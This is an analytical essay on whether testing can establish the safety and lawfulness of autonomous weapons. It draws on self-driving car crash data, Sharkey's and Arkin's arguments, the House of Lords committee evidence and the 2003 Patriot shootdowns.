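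A team's independence affects what it looks for as well as what it reports. A manufacturer's own staff share the designers' assumptions and may have reasons to stop early. The overlap between two separate teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams trained in the same place, because they will tend to find and miss the same weaknesses.

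Most red teams find some weaknesses, and the question is then whether they had found nearly all of them. The Good–Turing estimate helps answer this. It says that the chance of the next successful attack revealing a new weakness is roughly the share of successes so far that exploited a weakness no other attack used. If a team records 40 successful attacks and 10 of them fit that description, the next success has about a one in four chance of exposing a new weakness, so the team stopped too soon. If only one of the 40 did, more work of the same kind would add little, though a team with other skills might still find many new weaknesses.

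### The comparison with self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock made the argument from test mileage prominent. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars' safety by test driving before release, though pilot projects might help, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever the method.

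Testing can establish more about more common accidents. "Driving to Safety" estimates that about 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars have an injury rate no worse than that of human drivers.

Driverless taxis have since produced evidence on this scale. Waymo, the company with the most public data, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that outsiders can check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according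 to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This supports Kalra and Paddock more than it refutes them. The companies gathered most of the evidence after release, with paying passengers in the cars, and it is strongest for injuries, which are common enough to count. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but it includes at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. If that death counts as a failure, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo treats them as a check after the fact and uses a separate safety process to decide whether each new version is ready.

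The results also depend on location. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute's study found Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, mostly on city streets, when the company paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how they handle construction sites.

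Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, draws lessons for weapons from self-driving cars. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026, Geneva Centre for Security Policy) sorts California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. Half followed possible false detections, in which a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and was hit from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% followed missed detections, and 7% followed planning mistakes. Designers had anticipated only the last two causes, so 83% of the crashes had causes that came to light after the cars were on the road.

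A driverless car made by Cruise injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. A car with a human driver knocked her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her. It had no sensors to detect a person underneath it, and it then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A tester would have had to imagine the whole sequence to include it in a simulation. Cummings concludes that simulation alone can't prepare a weapon for use, and she calls on governments to pay for physical test ranges and agree on common test procedures. She prefers this to a ban, which she thinks is impractical because the same AI has so many civilian uses.

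Her evidence is good that tests before release miss important kinds of failure, but weaker on how dangerous those failures are, because she compares shares of crashes instead of rates. She is concerned that other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind in half of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But a share can rise because other crashes have become rarer. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about half of the crashes with injuries, yet its cars have them 48% less often than human drivers do.

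Weapons also lack much of what made the cars' record possible. A car can make many trips, while the munition destroys itself in use. Remote staff help driverless cars out of difficulties, as Cummings stresses, but an enemy can jam the munition's link to its operators. Enemies also try to make weapons fail, whereas other drivers rarely try to make a taxi crash. American law requires companies to report driverless car crashes, but armies seldom publish their weapons' failures.

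A test range can supply only part of this experience. Waymo's cars drove more than 82 million miles in the San Francisco area alone, among people whose actions nobody had planned, whereas testers place every lorry on a range. Most unplanned encounters begin only when the army uses the weapon, perhaps in small numbers at first, and an attack on the wrong vehicle may then leave no witness to report it.

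## Sharkey's argument that testing cannot guarantee lawful behaviour

Noel Sharkey's reasons for opposing autonomous weapons have changed over time. At first he argued mainly that machines lacked abilities the law requires. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, raised the concern that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants or keep an attack proportionate. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, gave three reasons why robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Robots had no sensors good enough to pick out civilians or surrendering soldiers, the law had no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and machines had no common sense for interpreting a battlefield.

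Some of this has dated, because recognition software has improved greatly since 2012 and now learns from labelled examples instead of a written definition. But people still have to label the examples. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 29 June, Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, points out that two people may label the same pictures differently, so 80% accuracy on one set of labels may not mean the same as 80% on another. Sharkey wrote in a footnote that he could not rule out an unforeseen breakthrough, though he thought nobody should rely on one when innocent lives were at stake.

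His argument about testing has aged better, because it depends less on what machines can do in a given year.

### The argument step by step

Sharkey put this argument to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 8 June 2023. His points form five steps, though he did not number them.

1. Engineers train a learned system on examples and test it on new examples from the same domain. A chess program meets unfamiliar games in its test, but they are all games of chess.
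2. War produces a possibly infinite number of circumstances that nobody anticipated, and many of them are deliberate tricks.
3. If engineers add a rule after a failure, the enemy can learn the rule and exploit it.
4. There is no formal way of testing an autonomous weapon, and none is in sight.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee that such a weapon will obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

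Sharkey made parts of this argument much earlier. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) wrote of an infinite number of circumstances in which lethal force would be wrong, such as when children are forced to carry empty rifles. In an article for the United Nations Association in Britain, written in about 2013, he challenged the Pentagon's policy, which told developers to minimise failures from causes including "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". He asked how they could do that, and how anyone could fully test a system against enemies who adapt.

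The word "infinite" makes the argument sound stronger than it is, because a finite number of tests can support a claim about an unlimited number of possible sorties, as the munition's 299 clean sorties did. The real difficulty is that testers cannot randomly sample the conditions of a war that has not happened, and the enemy will change the mix of those conditions.

The chess comparison fits ordinary machine learning better than a good weapons test, because red teams and opposing forces deliberately try to go beyond familiar situations. But they add only the situations they have thought of, so the comparison still partly applies.

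Sharkey's claim about formal testing is too broad, because engineers can prove that a weapon's software obeys some exactly stated rules. In an undated interview for the Russian International Affairs Council, Sharkey and Kanunnikova make a narrower claim, that there is no formal way to ensure that the programs would respect distinction and proportionality in the fog of war. This claim is correct, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove, and nobody has written "excessive" civilian harm as a formula. Sharkey supports legal reviews of new weapons but thinks it is almost impossible to review autonomous ones properly.

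### The marines and the coffin

Sharkey told the Lords about US marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway and were about to shoot when they noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let the men pass. Sharkey said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed all the men, and that if engineers trained it to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one. He gave no source for the story, so it is best treated as an illustration.

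The story illustrates the importance of context well, because a coffin changed what the marines thought they should do even though nobody had given them a rule about coffins. But it does not show that a weapon would have broken the law by attacking. The law of war generally permits attacks on enemy fighters who have neither surrendered nor been disabled by wounds, even if they are carrying a coffin, although harm to civilian mourners would count against the attack. The marines probably showed more restraint than the law required.

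Another of Sharkey's examples, the Harpy, fits his conclusion better. This older relative of the HAROP checks each radar signal against a database of friendly radars but, like the HAROP, cannot tell what the radar is mounted on.

For the second half of the coffin story, suppose that in one month 98 groups of mourners and 2 groups of disguised fighters carry coffins past the weapon. A rule to spare them all lets 2 groups of fighters escape, which the army can accept. The fighters then learn the rule, and the next month 150 groups of them carry coffins. The weapon still obeys the law, since it attacks nobody with a coffin, but it has become nearly useless. If the army deletes the rule, the weapon will attack the 98 groups of mourners as well. Sharkey's point about exploited rules is therefore mainly that the enemy can make the army give up either the weapon's usefulness or some of its protection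 for civilians.

Human soldiers face the same trick but can respond in more ways. A marine who suspects a fake funeral can order the men to stop and open the coffin, or warn the next patrol that afternoon. A loitering munition cannot search a coffin, and engineers need time to change its software and test it again. Until they do, an enemy who has fooled one munition can expect to fool every other one running the same software.

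### Why Sharkey accepts guns that shoot down shells

Sharkey opposes delegating the decision to kill people to machines, but he does not apply his argument to every weapon that fires by itself. He accepts defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, although he acknowledges that some have gone wrong.

Testing is more credible for these systems because the test measures nearly everything that matters.

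| | Gun that shoots down shells | Example munition | Weapon that targets people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must recognise | A fast object on a particular path | The shape and heat of an armoured vehicle | Whether a person is fighting, surrendering, wounded or a civilian |
| Harmless things that look similar | Few | Tractors, lorries, armoured ambulances | Most people nearby |
| What the enemy can change | Speed, angle and number, within the limits of physics | Paint, heat, position and nearby traffic | Clothing, behaviour and company |

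An army can test a gun that shoots down mortar shells by firing real shells over an empty range and counting how many it stops. The enemy may fire more shells or faster ones, but he cannot make a civilian vehicle such as a school bus move like a shell. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) gives similar reasons why these systems cause little controversy: they work within strict limits that they cannot change themselves, and shooting at incoming munitions raises few legal or ethical problems.

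Sharkey told Verdict in 2018 that the people on the spot matter too, because they can switch these defensive systems off. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its pursuit of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, warned the Lords against drawing too many lessons from defensive weapons, because their operators are on the spot and can look out of the window. That doesn't help with a weapon that roams and chooses its own targets.

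These systems can still make mistakes. Nolan mentioned the Patriot air-defence system, which has hit friendly aircraft. In a note added to the transcript, Yusef blames the Phalanx for destroying an Iranian passenger jet during the Iran–Iraq war, but that is wrong. The crew of an American cruiser fired guided missiles at the jet in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter.

Sharkey also described REDOWL, a device that located snipers by sound and could turn to shoot them. Ricochets confused it, and it might have shot a friendly soldier firing back at the sniper. Sharkey says this is why it was never deployed. The example supports his claim that war confuses sensors, but it also shows that people can find such a fault and keep the weapon out of service.

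The example munition is a difficult case for Sharkey, because he accepts weapons that react to military objects, and a tank is one. But the munition differs from the Phalanx because its target has people inside and may not be attacking anyone when the munition finds it, and no operator is close enough to check.

### Predictability, stale data and scripted context

Three other witnesses, none of them neutral, raised objections that don't depend on Sharkey's claim about endless surprises. Richard Moyes coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and Nolan has worked with it. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons, had until recently co-chaired the London committee of Human Rights Watch.

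Moyes starts from the fact that the laws of war bind people. The commander who launches the munition must judge the likely harm to civilians in that attack, so he needs to know what will trigger the weapon and to be able to limit where and for how long it operates. He cannot work out the risk on a road beside a busy market from a failure rate of 1 in 100 sorties averaged over all kinds of farmland. Testers can help by reporting results separately for quiet and crowded roads. If a weapon kept learning its target profile after launch, however, their results would not help him, because the weapon in the air would no longer be the one they tested. Moyes would prohibit such weapons.

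Nolan doubts that a commander can make this judgement if the software chooses the exact target, time and place. She explained that in a system of many interacting parts, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially. She also retold safety researcher Nancy Leveson's story of a navy pilot who selected a dummy missile and fired it during a training exercise. The aircraft's software detected that something was blocking that missile's tube and switched to another tube, which held a live missile. The switch would have been useful in combat, but the software had no information that this was an exercise.

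Nolan argued more generally that designers have to write down in advance what an autonomous system should do in each context. Once testers have heard the story, they can add training exercises to their list, but they will have more trouble with contexts nobody has written down. She also questioned the military value of autonomous attacks on a tank column, because a commander may prefer to wait until the column enters a ravine. The example munition would attack the first tank it recognised, and would pass a test against its specification by doing so.

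Walker objects that an autonomous weapon has to act on information that may be missing, duplicated, contradictory or out of date, and that there is little realistic combat data to train it on. Checking the sensors often takes a lot of computing power, but the weapon's picture of its surroundings goes out of date if it checks them rarely. Suppose the munition updates its map of nearby traffic every 5 seconds. A bus travelling at 40 km/h covers about 55 metres in that time, which is more than the 50-metre margin the army set around civilian vehicles.

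Walker also asked how a weapon should adjust its existing picture when new readings contradict it. He overstated the problem when he said no university was working on this, since engineers have used mathematical filters to combine old estimates with new measurements since the 1960s. His last point is stronger. If one machine is behind a hill when a software update goes out, the commander may not know whether it received the update, or therefore which test results apply to it. Better engineering could still address much of Walker's concern, because testers can measure the effect of old data and the army can refuse to launch a munition whose software version is unconfirmed.

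### No soldier comes with a guarantee either

A defender of the munition can accept all of Sharkey's premises and still reject the demand for a guarantee. No army can guarantee that a missile will not stray or that a frightened soldier will not shoot a civilian. Armies send soldiers to war after training that cannot test them on every situation they will meet. If weapons needed a guarantee of lawful behaviour, armies would also have to give up artillery, aircraft and infantry. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and it does not treat every mistake as a crime.

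This reply defeats the argument if "guarantee" means certainty. Sharkey acknowledged in *Killing Made Easy* that the law might allow a robot to make lethal errors, as long as the civilian deaths were proportionate to the military advantage. The reply does not defeat the more modest claim that tests cannot provide enough evidence to trust the weapon. To answer that claim, the army has to say how much evidence would be enough.

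The comparison with soldiers also overlooks a distinction between two kinds of trust, which Regan and Davidovic (2023) take from Roff and Danks in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*. People can trust a machine because it has behaved predictably, but they trust one another partly because they know each other's values and can guess how those values will apply in a new situation. An officer who has seen a recruit handle ten difficult situations sensibly can infer something about the eleventh, whereas a network that has classified ten scenes correctly may fail on the next for a reason that would never mislead a person.

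Sharkey answers the comparison with human soldiers by arguing that a court can hold a soldier accountable, whereas punishing a robot makes no more sense than threatening a washing machine. Blame for a robot's mistake could fall on the manufacturer, the programmer, the commander or the official who approved the robot's use, and each could blame another. Test records may help investigators find the cause of a failure, but they can't establish who should be held responsible. States can decide that in advance, and according to Yusef, they agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for using weapons.

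#### Smaller areas and slower fielding

Another reply is that the possible surprises are not unlimited. The munition flies over farmland by day, for half an hour, and looks only for armoured vehicles, so it will not have to decide what to do about men with a coffin. Nolan, though a critic, welcomed limits on time, area and target type, and wanted armies to ask whether they had tested a weapon in the context where they planned to use it.

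Sharkey partly agrees. In *Killing Made Easy* he discusses the BLU-108, a munition that drops four small warheads that detect hot objects such as vehicles. The warheads cannot tell a military truck from a bus, so a person has to choose carefully where to use them. But they reach only about 250 metres in each direction, while the autonomous robots he feared were limited only by their fuel. If the BLU-108 covers a circle of that radius, the example munition searches an area about 500 times as large.

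Small areas and short flights remove many accidental surprises but fewer deliberate ones, because an enemy can drive civilian lorries into the square or load refugees into a captured troop carrier. Tank crews can also try to surrender anywhere. A weaker version of the premise about unanticipated circumstances therefore still holds, and how strongly it supports Sharkey's argument depends on how much an enemy can do inside the square during the half hour.

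Regan and Davidovic make the strongest case for testing because they concede so much to the critics. They describe the range of scenarios to test as "immense, if not infinite", and they accept that results will generalise less well than they do for conventional weapons. They conclude that a state must test rigorously before fielding, keep testing throughout the weapon's life and repeat some tests whenever it enters a new environment. They add that engineers should design the weapon to fail harmlessly, and that testers should compare it with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. They would then have the army field it gradually, as a hospital lets a junior doctor handle safer cases unsupervised before riskier ones.

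For the munition, gradual fielding could begin with a reusable drone that flies over the real front and proposes targets while an operator makes every decision. If the software proposed no wrong target in 500 independent flights, the army could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 0.6% of flights under those conditions. These flights would sample the actual war, which a test range cannot do. However, the enemy has little reason to design tricks against the software while a person still checks every target, so the clean record may predate any attempt to fool it.

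Sharkey doubts that states would be patient enough. In the article from about 2013, he asked whether the United States would hold its own weapons back if a rival had already deployed some. Regan and Davidovic share this fear and spend much of their paper on ways to prevent this outcome, such as publishing test procedures and not boasting of a decisive advantage. Governments have agreed on no binding rules after 13 years of UN talks, according to Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026).

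### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

In her evidence, Yusef described an image-recognition program that had classified a cat as a dog. Lord Sarfraz, a member of the committee, said he had recently made a similar mistake. "I assume you did not shoot it," she replied. But soldiers do sometimes shoot the wrong person, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has based an argument on that fact.

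Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* argues that engineers may eventually be able to build autonomous weapons that kill fewer civilians than human fighters do. He therefore considers calls for a ban premature, though he wants any introduction to be restricted, careful and gradual. According to Sharkey, Arkin was troubled by an official survey that reported unethical behaviour and attitudes among many US soldiers and marines in Iraq. Robots do not feel anger or want revenge. Arkin notes that the US Army Research Office helped to fund the work.

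Sharkey's most effective answer is that Arkin's system relied on other people to build the sensors and software that would supply information about the scene. The system would apply rules from the laws of war to that information, but it could not itself tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank, and better rules would not help if the weapon misidentified its target.

He also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin proposed giving a robot "guilt", which Sharkey reproduces as a formula:

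> if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is a number that rises each time a person reports an ethical violation. When it passes the limit Max_guilt, the set of lethal actions open to the robot, P_l-ethical, becomes empty and the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests calling it a "weapons disabler". He is right that the word "guilt" overstates what the mechanism does, but such a simple mechanism can still prevent harm, and he accepts that safety limits of this kind could reduce civilian deaths. This limit would be useless for the munition, because it takes effect only after a violation and the munition attacks only once.

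Sharkey would rather spend the money on training and supervising soldiers, and he points out that a machine without anger also has no sympathy. This does not refute Arkin, because if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than better-trained soldiers, their lack of sympathy would be a weak reason to prefer the soldiers.

Arkin's claim is empirical, so armies could test it. The munition has to do better than what it would replace, which is a similar drone whose operator approves each attack, not an angry infantryman searching a village. Suppose crews attack the wrong vehicle on 2% of sorties and the munition does so on 1%. Testers would need about 1,800 sorties by each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Tests can measure this standard, unlike a guarantee of lawful behaviour, but the result would apply only to the conditions tested. Sharkey's problem of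 an enemy who adapts would remain, because the enemy might fool the software more easily than it could fool the crews.

### Delegating the decision to kill

Sharkey makes a separate argument about dignity. In the interview with Kanunnikova, he says that delegating life-and-death decisions to a machine is an affront to human dignity, whether or not the machine follows the law. Even if the munition flew a million sorties without a wrongful engagement, which would answer most worries about its reliability, software would still have chosen which crews died.

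The difference became clear when Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, asked the June witnesses to support a policy of proceeding with caution. Under this policy, an army would field only weapons whose behaviour a commander could predict, and would hand over judgements of distinction and proportionality only after someone had proved that machines could make them. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, replied that nobody could ever prove this, because only humans can make such judgements. Houghton was concerned with whether a machine reaches the right answers, which tests can partly measure. Enemark meant that making such a judgement requires taking responsibility for it, which a machine could not do even if it always gave the right answer.

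This objection has powerful supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called AI-controlled weapons "morally repugnant" (Semafor, *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons*, July 2026). In August, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously (Fortune, 2026). Their appeal did not call for a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

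Semafor also cites a philosopher who argued in 2022 that robots would spare young men and women the "moral burden" of war. Another possible reply is that artillery crews already kill people they never see, and that the victim of a shell gains little dignity from a person having chosen the coordinates. Moyes sees a difference in how the weapon selects its victims, because a system that identifies people from sensor data and kills them reduces them to data points, and nobody considers whether to use force against that particular person.

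It is less clear whether the objection covers a munition that looks for vehicles. J. S. Canning, a US Navy engineer, suggested that machines should target only other machines and leave human targets to humans. Sharkey answered in *Killing Made Easy* that a weapon usually cannot be hit without hitting the person using it, and the crew of a tank would be inside. Moyes wants to ban systems that target people but would regulate many of those that target objects, so he might accept the munition if its area and flight time were limited enough. If it targeted only uncrewed vehicles, the moral objection would be much weaker, although the munition could still mistake a farmer's tractor for a target.

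## Failures that appear only when systems meet

Sharkey also told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that no amount of simulation will show how an autonomous weapon behaves in battle, "particularly against other military systems". An army can test its weapon against everything it owns, but not against enemy software it has never seen. Sharkey was short of time and gave no example.

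Unlike his argument from unanticipated circumstances, which relies partly on enemy tricks, this one holds even if nobody intends to deceive, because two programs can together do something that neither designer wanted. Suppose enemy tanks carry a device that detects an approaching drone and releases smoke. If the example munition loses its target during the dive, it heads for whichever vehicle within 50 metres now scores highest. On the army's range, where only dust hides a tank, the munition usually finds the same tank again. In war the smoke hides the tank completely, so a nearby lorry scores highest and the munition heads for it.

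An army that knew about the device would have tested the munition in smoke, but armies have good reasons to keep such things secret. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) points out that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, and that an enemy who can predict a system's behaviour can exploit it.

### Two safe rules that fail together

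Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, patrol a border with armed drones. Each side has programmed its drones to warn strangers before they shoot.

- A Blue drone warns a stranger by pointing its targeting radar at it. It fires if the stranger jams its signals.
- A Red drone warns a stranger by jamming its signals. It fires if the stranger points a targeting radar at it.

| | Meets a Blue drone | Meets a Red drone |
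|---|---|---|
| Blue drone | Both use radar, nobody fires | Both fire |
| Red drone | Both fire | Both jam, nobody fires |

Two hypothetical countries, Blue and Red, could each run thousands of tests in which their own drones face each other and none fires. If a Blue drone then met a Red one, each could give what its designers consider a warning, and the other's software could treat that warning as an attack.

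The fight can then grow. Suppose Blue's command software launches 0.9 drones for every Red drone it detects, and Red's launches 1.5 for every Blue one. Each program responds once and stops if the enemy's numbers stay steady, but when the two programs face each other, every full exchange multiplies Red's force by 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35. Ten Red drones become about 200 after ten exchanges. Those 20 responses take 100 seconds if each takes 5 seconds. If an officer needs 10 minutes to approve each one, they take more than three hours, and someone will probably have called the other side by then.

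The numbers grow whenever the two ratios multiply to more than 1. Red's engineers could have noticed the danger by running their program against a copy of itself. Blue's engineers would have missed it with the same test, because 0.9 × 0.9 is less than 1 and the simulated fight would have died away.

Even an army that knew all the enemy's software would have many combinations to test. If it has 10 systems, each in 5 software versions because not every unit has the latest update, and faces 10 types of enemy system, there are 500 pairings. If each enemy system also had five versions, there would be 2,500. With only one version of each enemy system, ten kinds of terrain and five enemy tactics would still turn the 500 pairings into 25,000 cases. If two different friendly systems meet one enemy system together, there are 11,250 combinations before the terrain is varied. Flying 299 sorties without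 a failure for each of the original 500 pairings would take 149,500 sorties.

Testers can shorten the list of systems to test together, since many would never meet and a well-chosen sample can cover the rest fairly efficiently. But they cannot sample enemy software they do not have, so there they rely on intelligence and guesswork.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, systems belonging to the same coalition interacted with fatal results. The American Patriot air-defence system tracks incoming objects by radar and classifies them with software. Its crews in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

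On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

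The inquiry found eight contributory factors. Engineers had based the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types in use worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. The crew lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals the aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Its published route home did not reflect where the Patriot batteries were.

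The crew had followed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

A day later, according to Scharre, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the pilot believed he was facing an enemy missile battery.

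On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre writes that the Army had put its batteries on standby after the Tornado's loss. One battery then detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as it was ready. It is unclear why the missile hit the F/A-18, though the missile's seeker may have locked on to the nearest aircraft. The Defense Science Board gives a slightly different account, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile.

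The board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile, and the Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic operation for heavy missile attacks. With some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. If there were three million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce three accidents. The record looks much worse as a share of Patriot's engagements, because 2 of the 11 were against friendly aircraft.

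Only the F/A-18 shootdown resembles what an autonomous weapon would do, because a person approved the shot at the Tornado. The British inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the word there refers to the battery working apart from its headquarters.

### What a red team could have found

The Pentagon's test office reviewed Patriot's earlier testing in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, part of its report for 2004. The newest version had performed well in operational tests against a limited set of threats, but the testers had only one simulator that could feed artificial flights to real equipment, so they could test only one battery at a time. The office wanted one or two more simulators, and tests during allied exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. It had not yet received enough data from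 the war for a full evaluation.

A red team could have found several of the faults, though some only under particular conditions.

| Fault | Could an adversarial test have found it? |
|---|---|
| The missile criteria also fitted a landing Tornado | Yes, by flying friendly aircraft towards a battery on many paths without identification signals |
| Crews trusted the software too much | Yes, by mixing false alarms into drills and counting the launches |
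| Bringing the battery to "ready" made it fire | Yes, by feeding the crew a false missile track |
| The battery lacked communications and codes | Only if the team took them away, as an enemy or a late delivery might |
| Interference created a false missile | Perhaps, in a test with several radars close together |
| The Tornado's identification system failed silently | Not by attacking Patriot, but a bench test that cut the system's power could have shown it |

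The table looks more encouraging in hindsight than it should, because a red team in 2002 would have had to pick these tests from thousands of others. Some failures were already known. Exercises had repeatedly shown that the encrypted identification system worked badly, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that this never led to a lasting fix. Scharre reports that Patriot batteries had also "fired" on friendly aircraft many times in training.

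The shootdowns therefore show a failure to test systems together and act on the results, more than a limit of testing itself. The coalition owned every system involved and could have tested them against one another before the war. Sharkey's objection applies to the harder case where one system belongs to the enemy.

### Accidents that no single part explains

Scharre explains the shootdowns with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow's main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In 1979, a leaking seal led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps, a closed valve cut off the emergency supply and another valve stuck open, all within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes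 to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

Testing also misses interactions that seem obvious afterwards. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. The engineers knew about the line, but the tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

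Scharre asks how much damage a failing weapon can do before somebody stops it. He compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen. A Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, so it has much more time to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A semi-autonomous drone would also search a wide area, but a person would have to approve each target and could stop the attacks after one mistake. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until its missiles ran out. The example munition is closest to the Harpy because it searches for 30 minutes and has one warhead.

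The danger increases when many copies of a weapon fly at once. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions every day. If each has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful engagement, the army should expect about one a day, and the chance of ten or more in a day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that a shared fault makes all 100 fail together, but only on one day in 100. The average is still one a day, but on the bad day there are 100 wrongful engagements, perhaps all against the army's own tanks. The failure rate averaged over sorties is the same in both cases.

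Scharre contrasts this with human soldiers, who rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. He is right, but he somewhat overstates the contrast, because the Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system and fire early. Other crews might well have made the same decision about the Tornado. Still, people could stop the batteries after each accident, and Scharre argues that a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft.

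His claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period is less informative than it sounds, because any system with a failure rate above zero will eventually fail. The theory does not predict whether that will take a week or a century, but it does give a reason to distrust low estimates of risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

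Careful organisations can greatly reduce accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon.

### Whether a person in the loop is enough

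Scharre's preferred safeguard is to have a person approve each attack. Because the machine must pause for approval between attacks, a fault cannot spread through all of them. He would rely on the machine for precision and speed, and accept full autonomy only where the military need was very strong.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is gloomier. Its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) also starts from Perrow's theory, but argues that teams of people and machines will not prevent such accidents on their own. A person who supervises a complicated machine may not understand well what it is doing, yet has to take over at the worst moment. Supervisors who cannot understand the machine may serve mainly as somebody to blame. UNIDIR adds that backup systems can themselves cause accidents, because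 they encourage users to take risks and give the system more parts that can interact.

The Tornado case supports UNIDIR on this point, since the person in the loop approved the software's mistake. Scharre acknowledges the problem and thinks training can reduce it. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a person in the loop can limit the number of mistakes without preventing the first one. They are also not independent, because Scharre took part in the expert meeting behind UNIDIR's paper.

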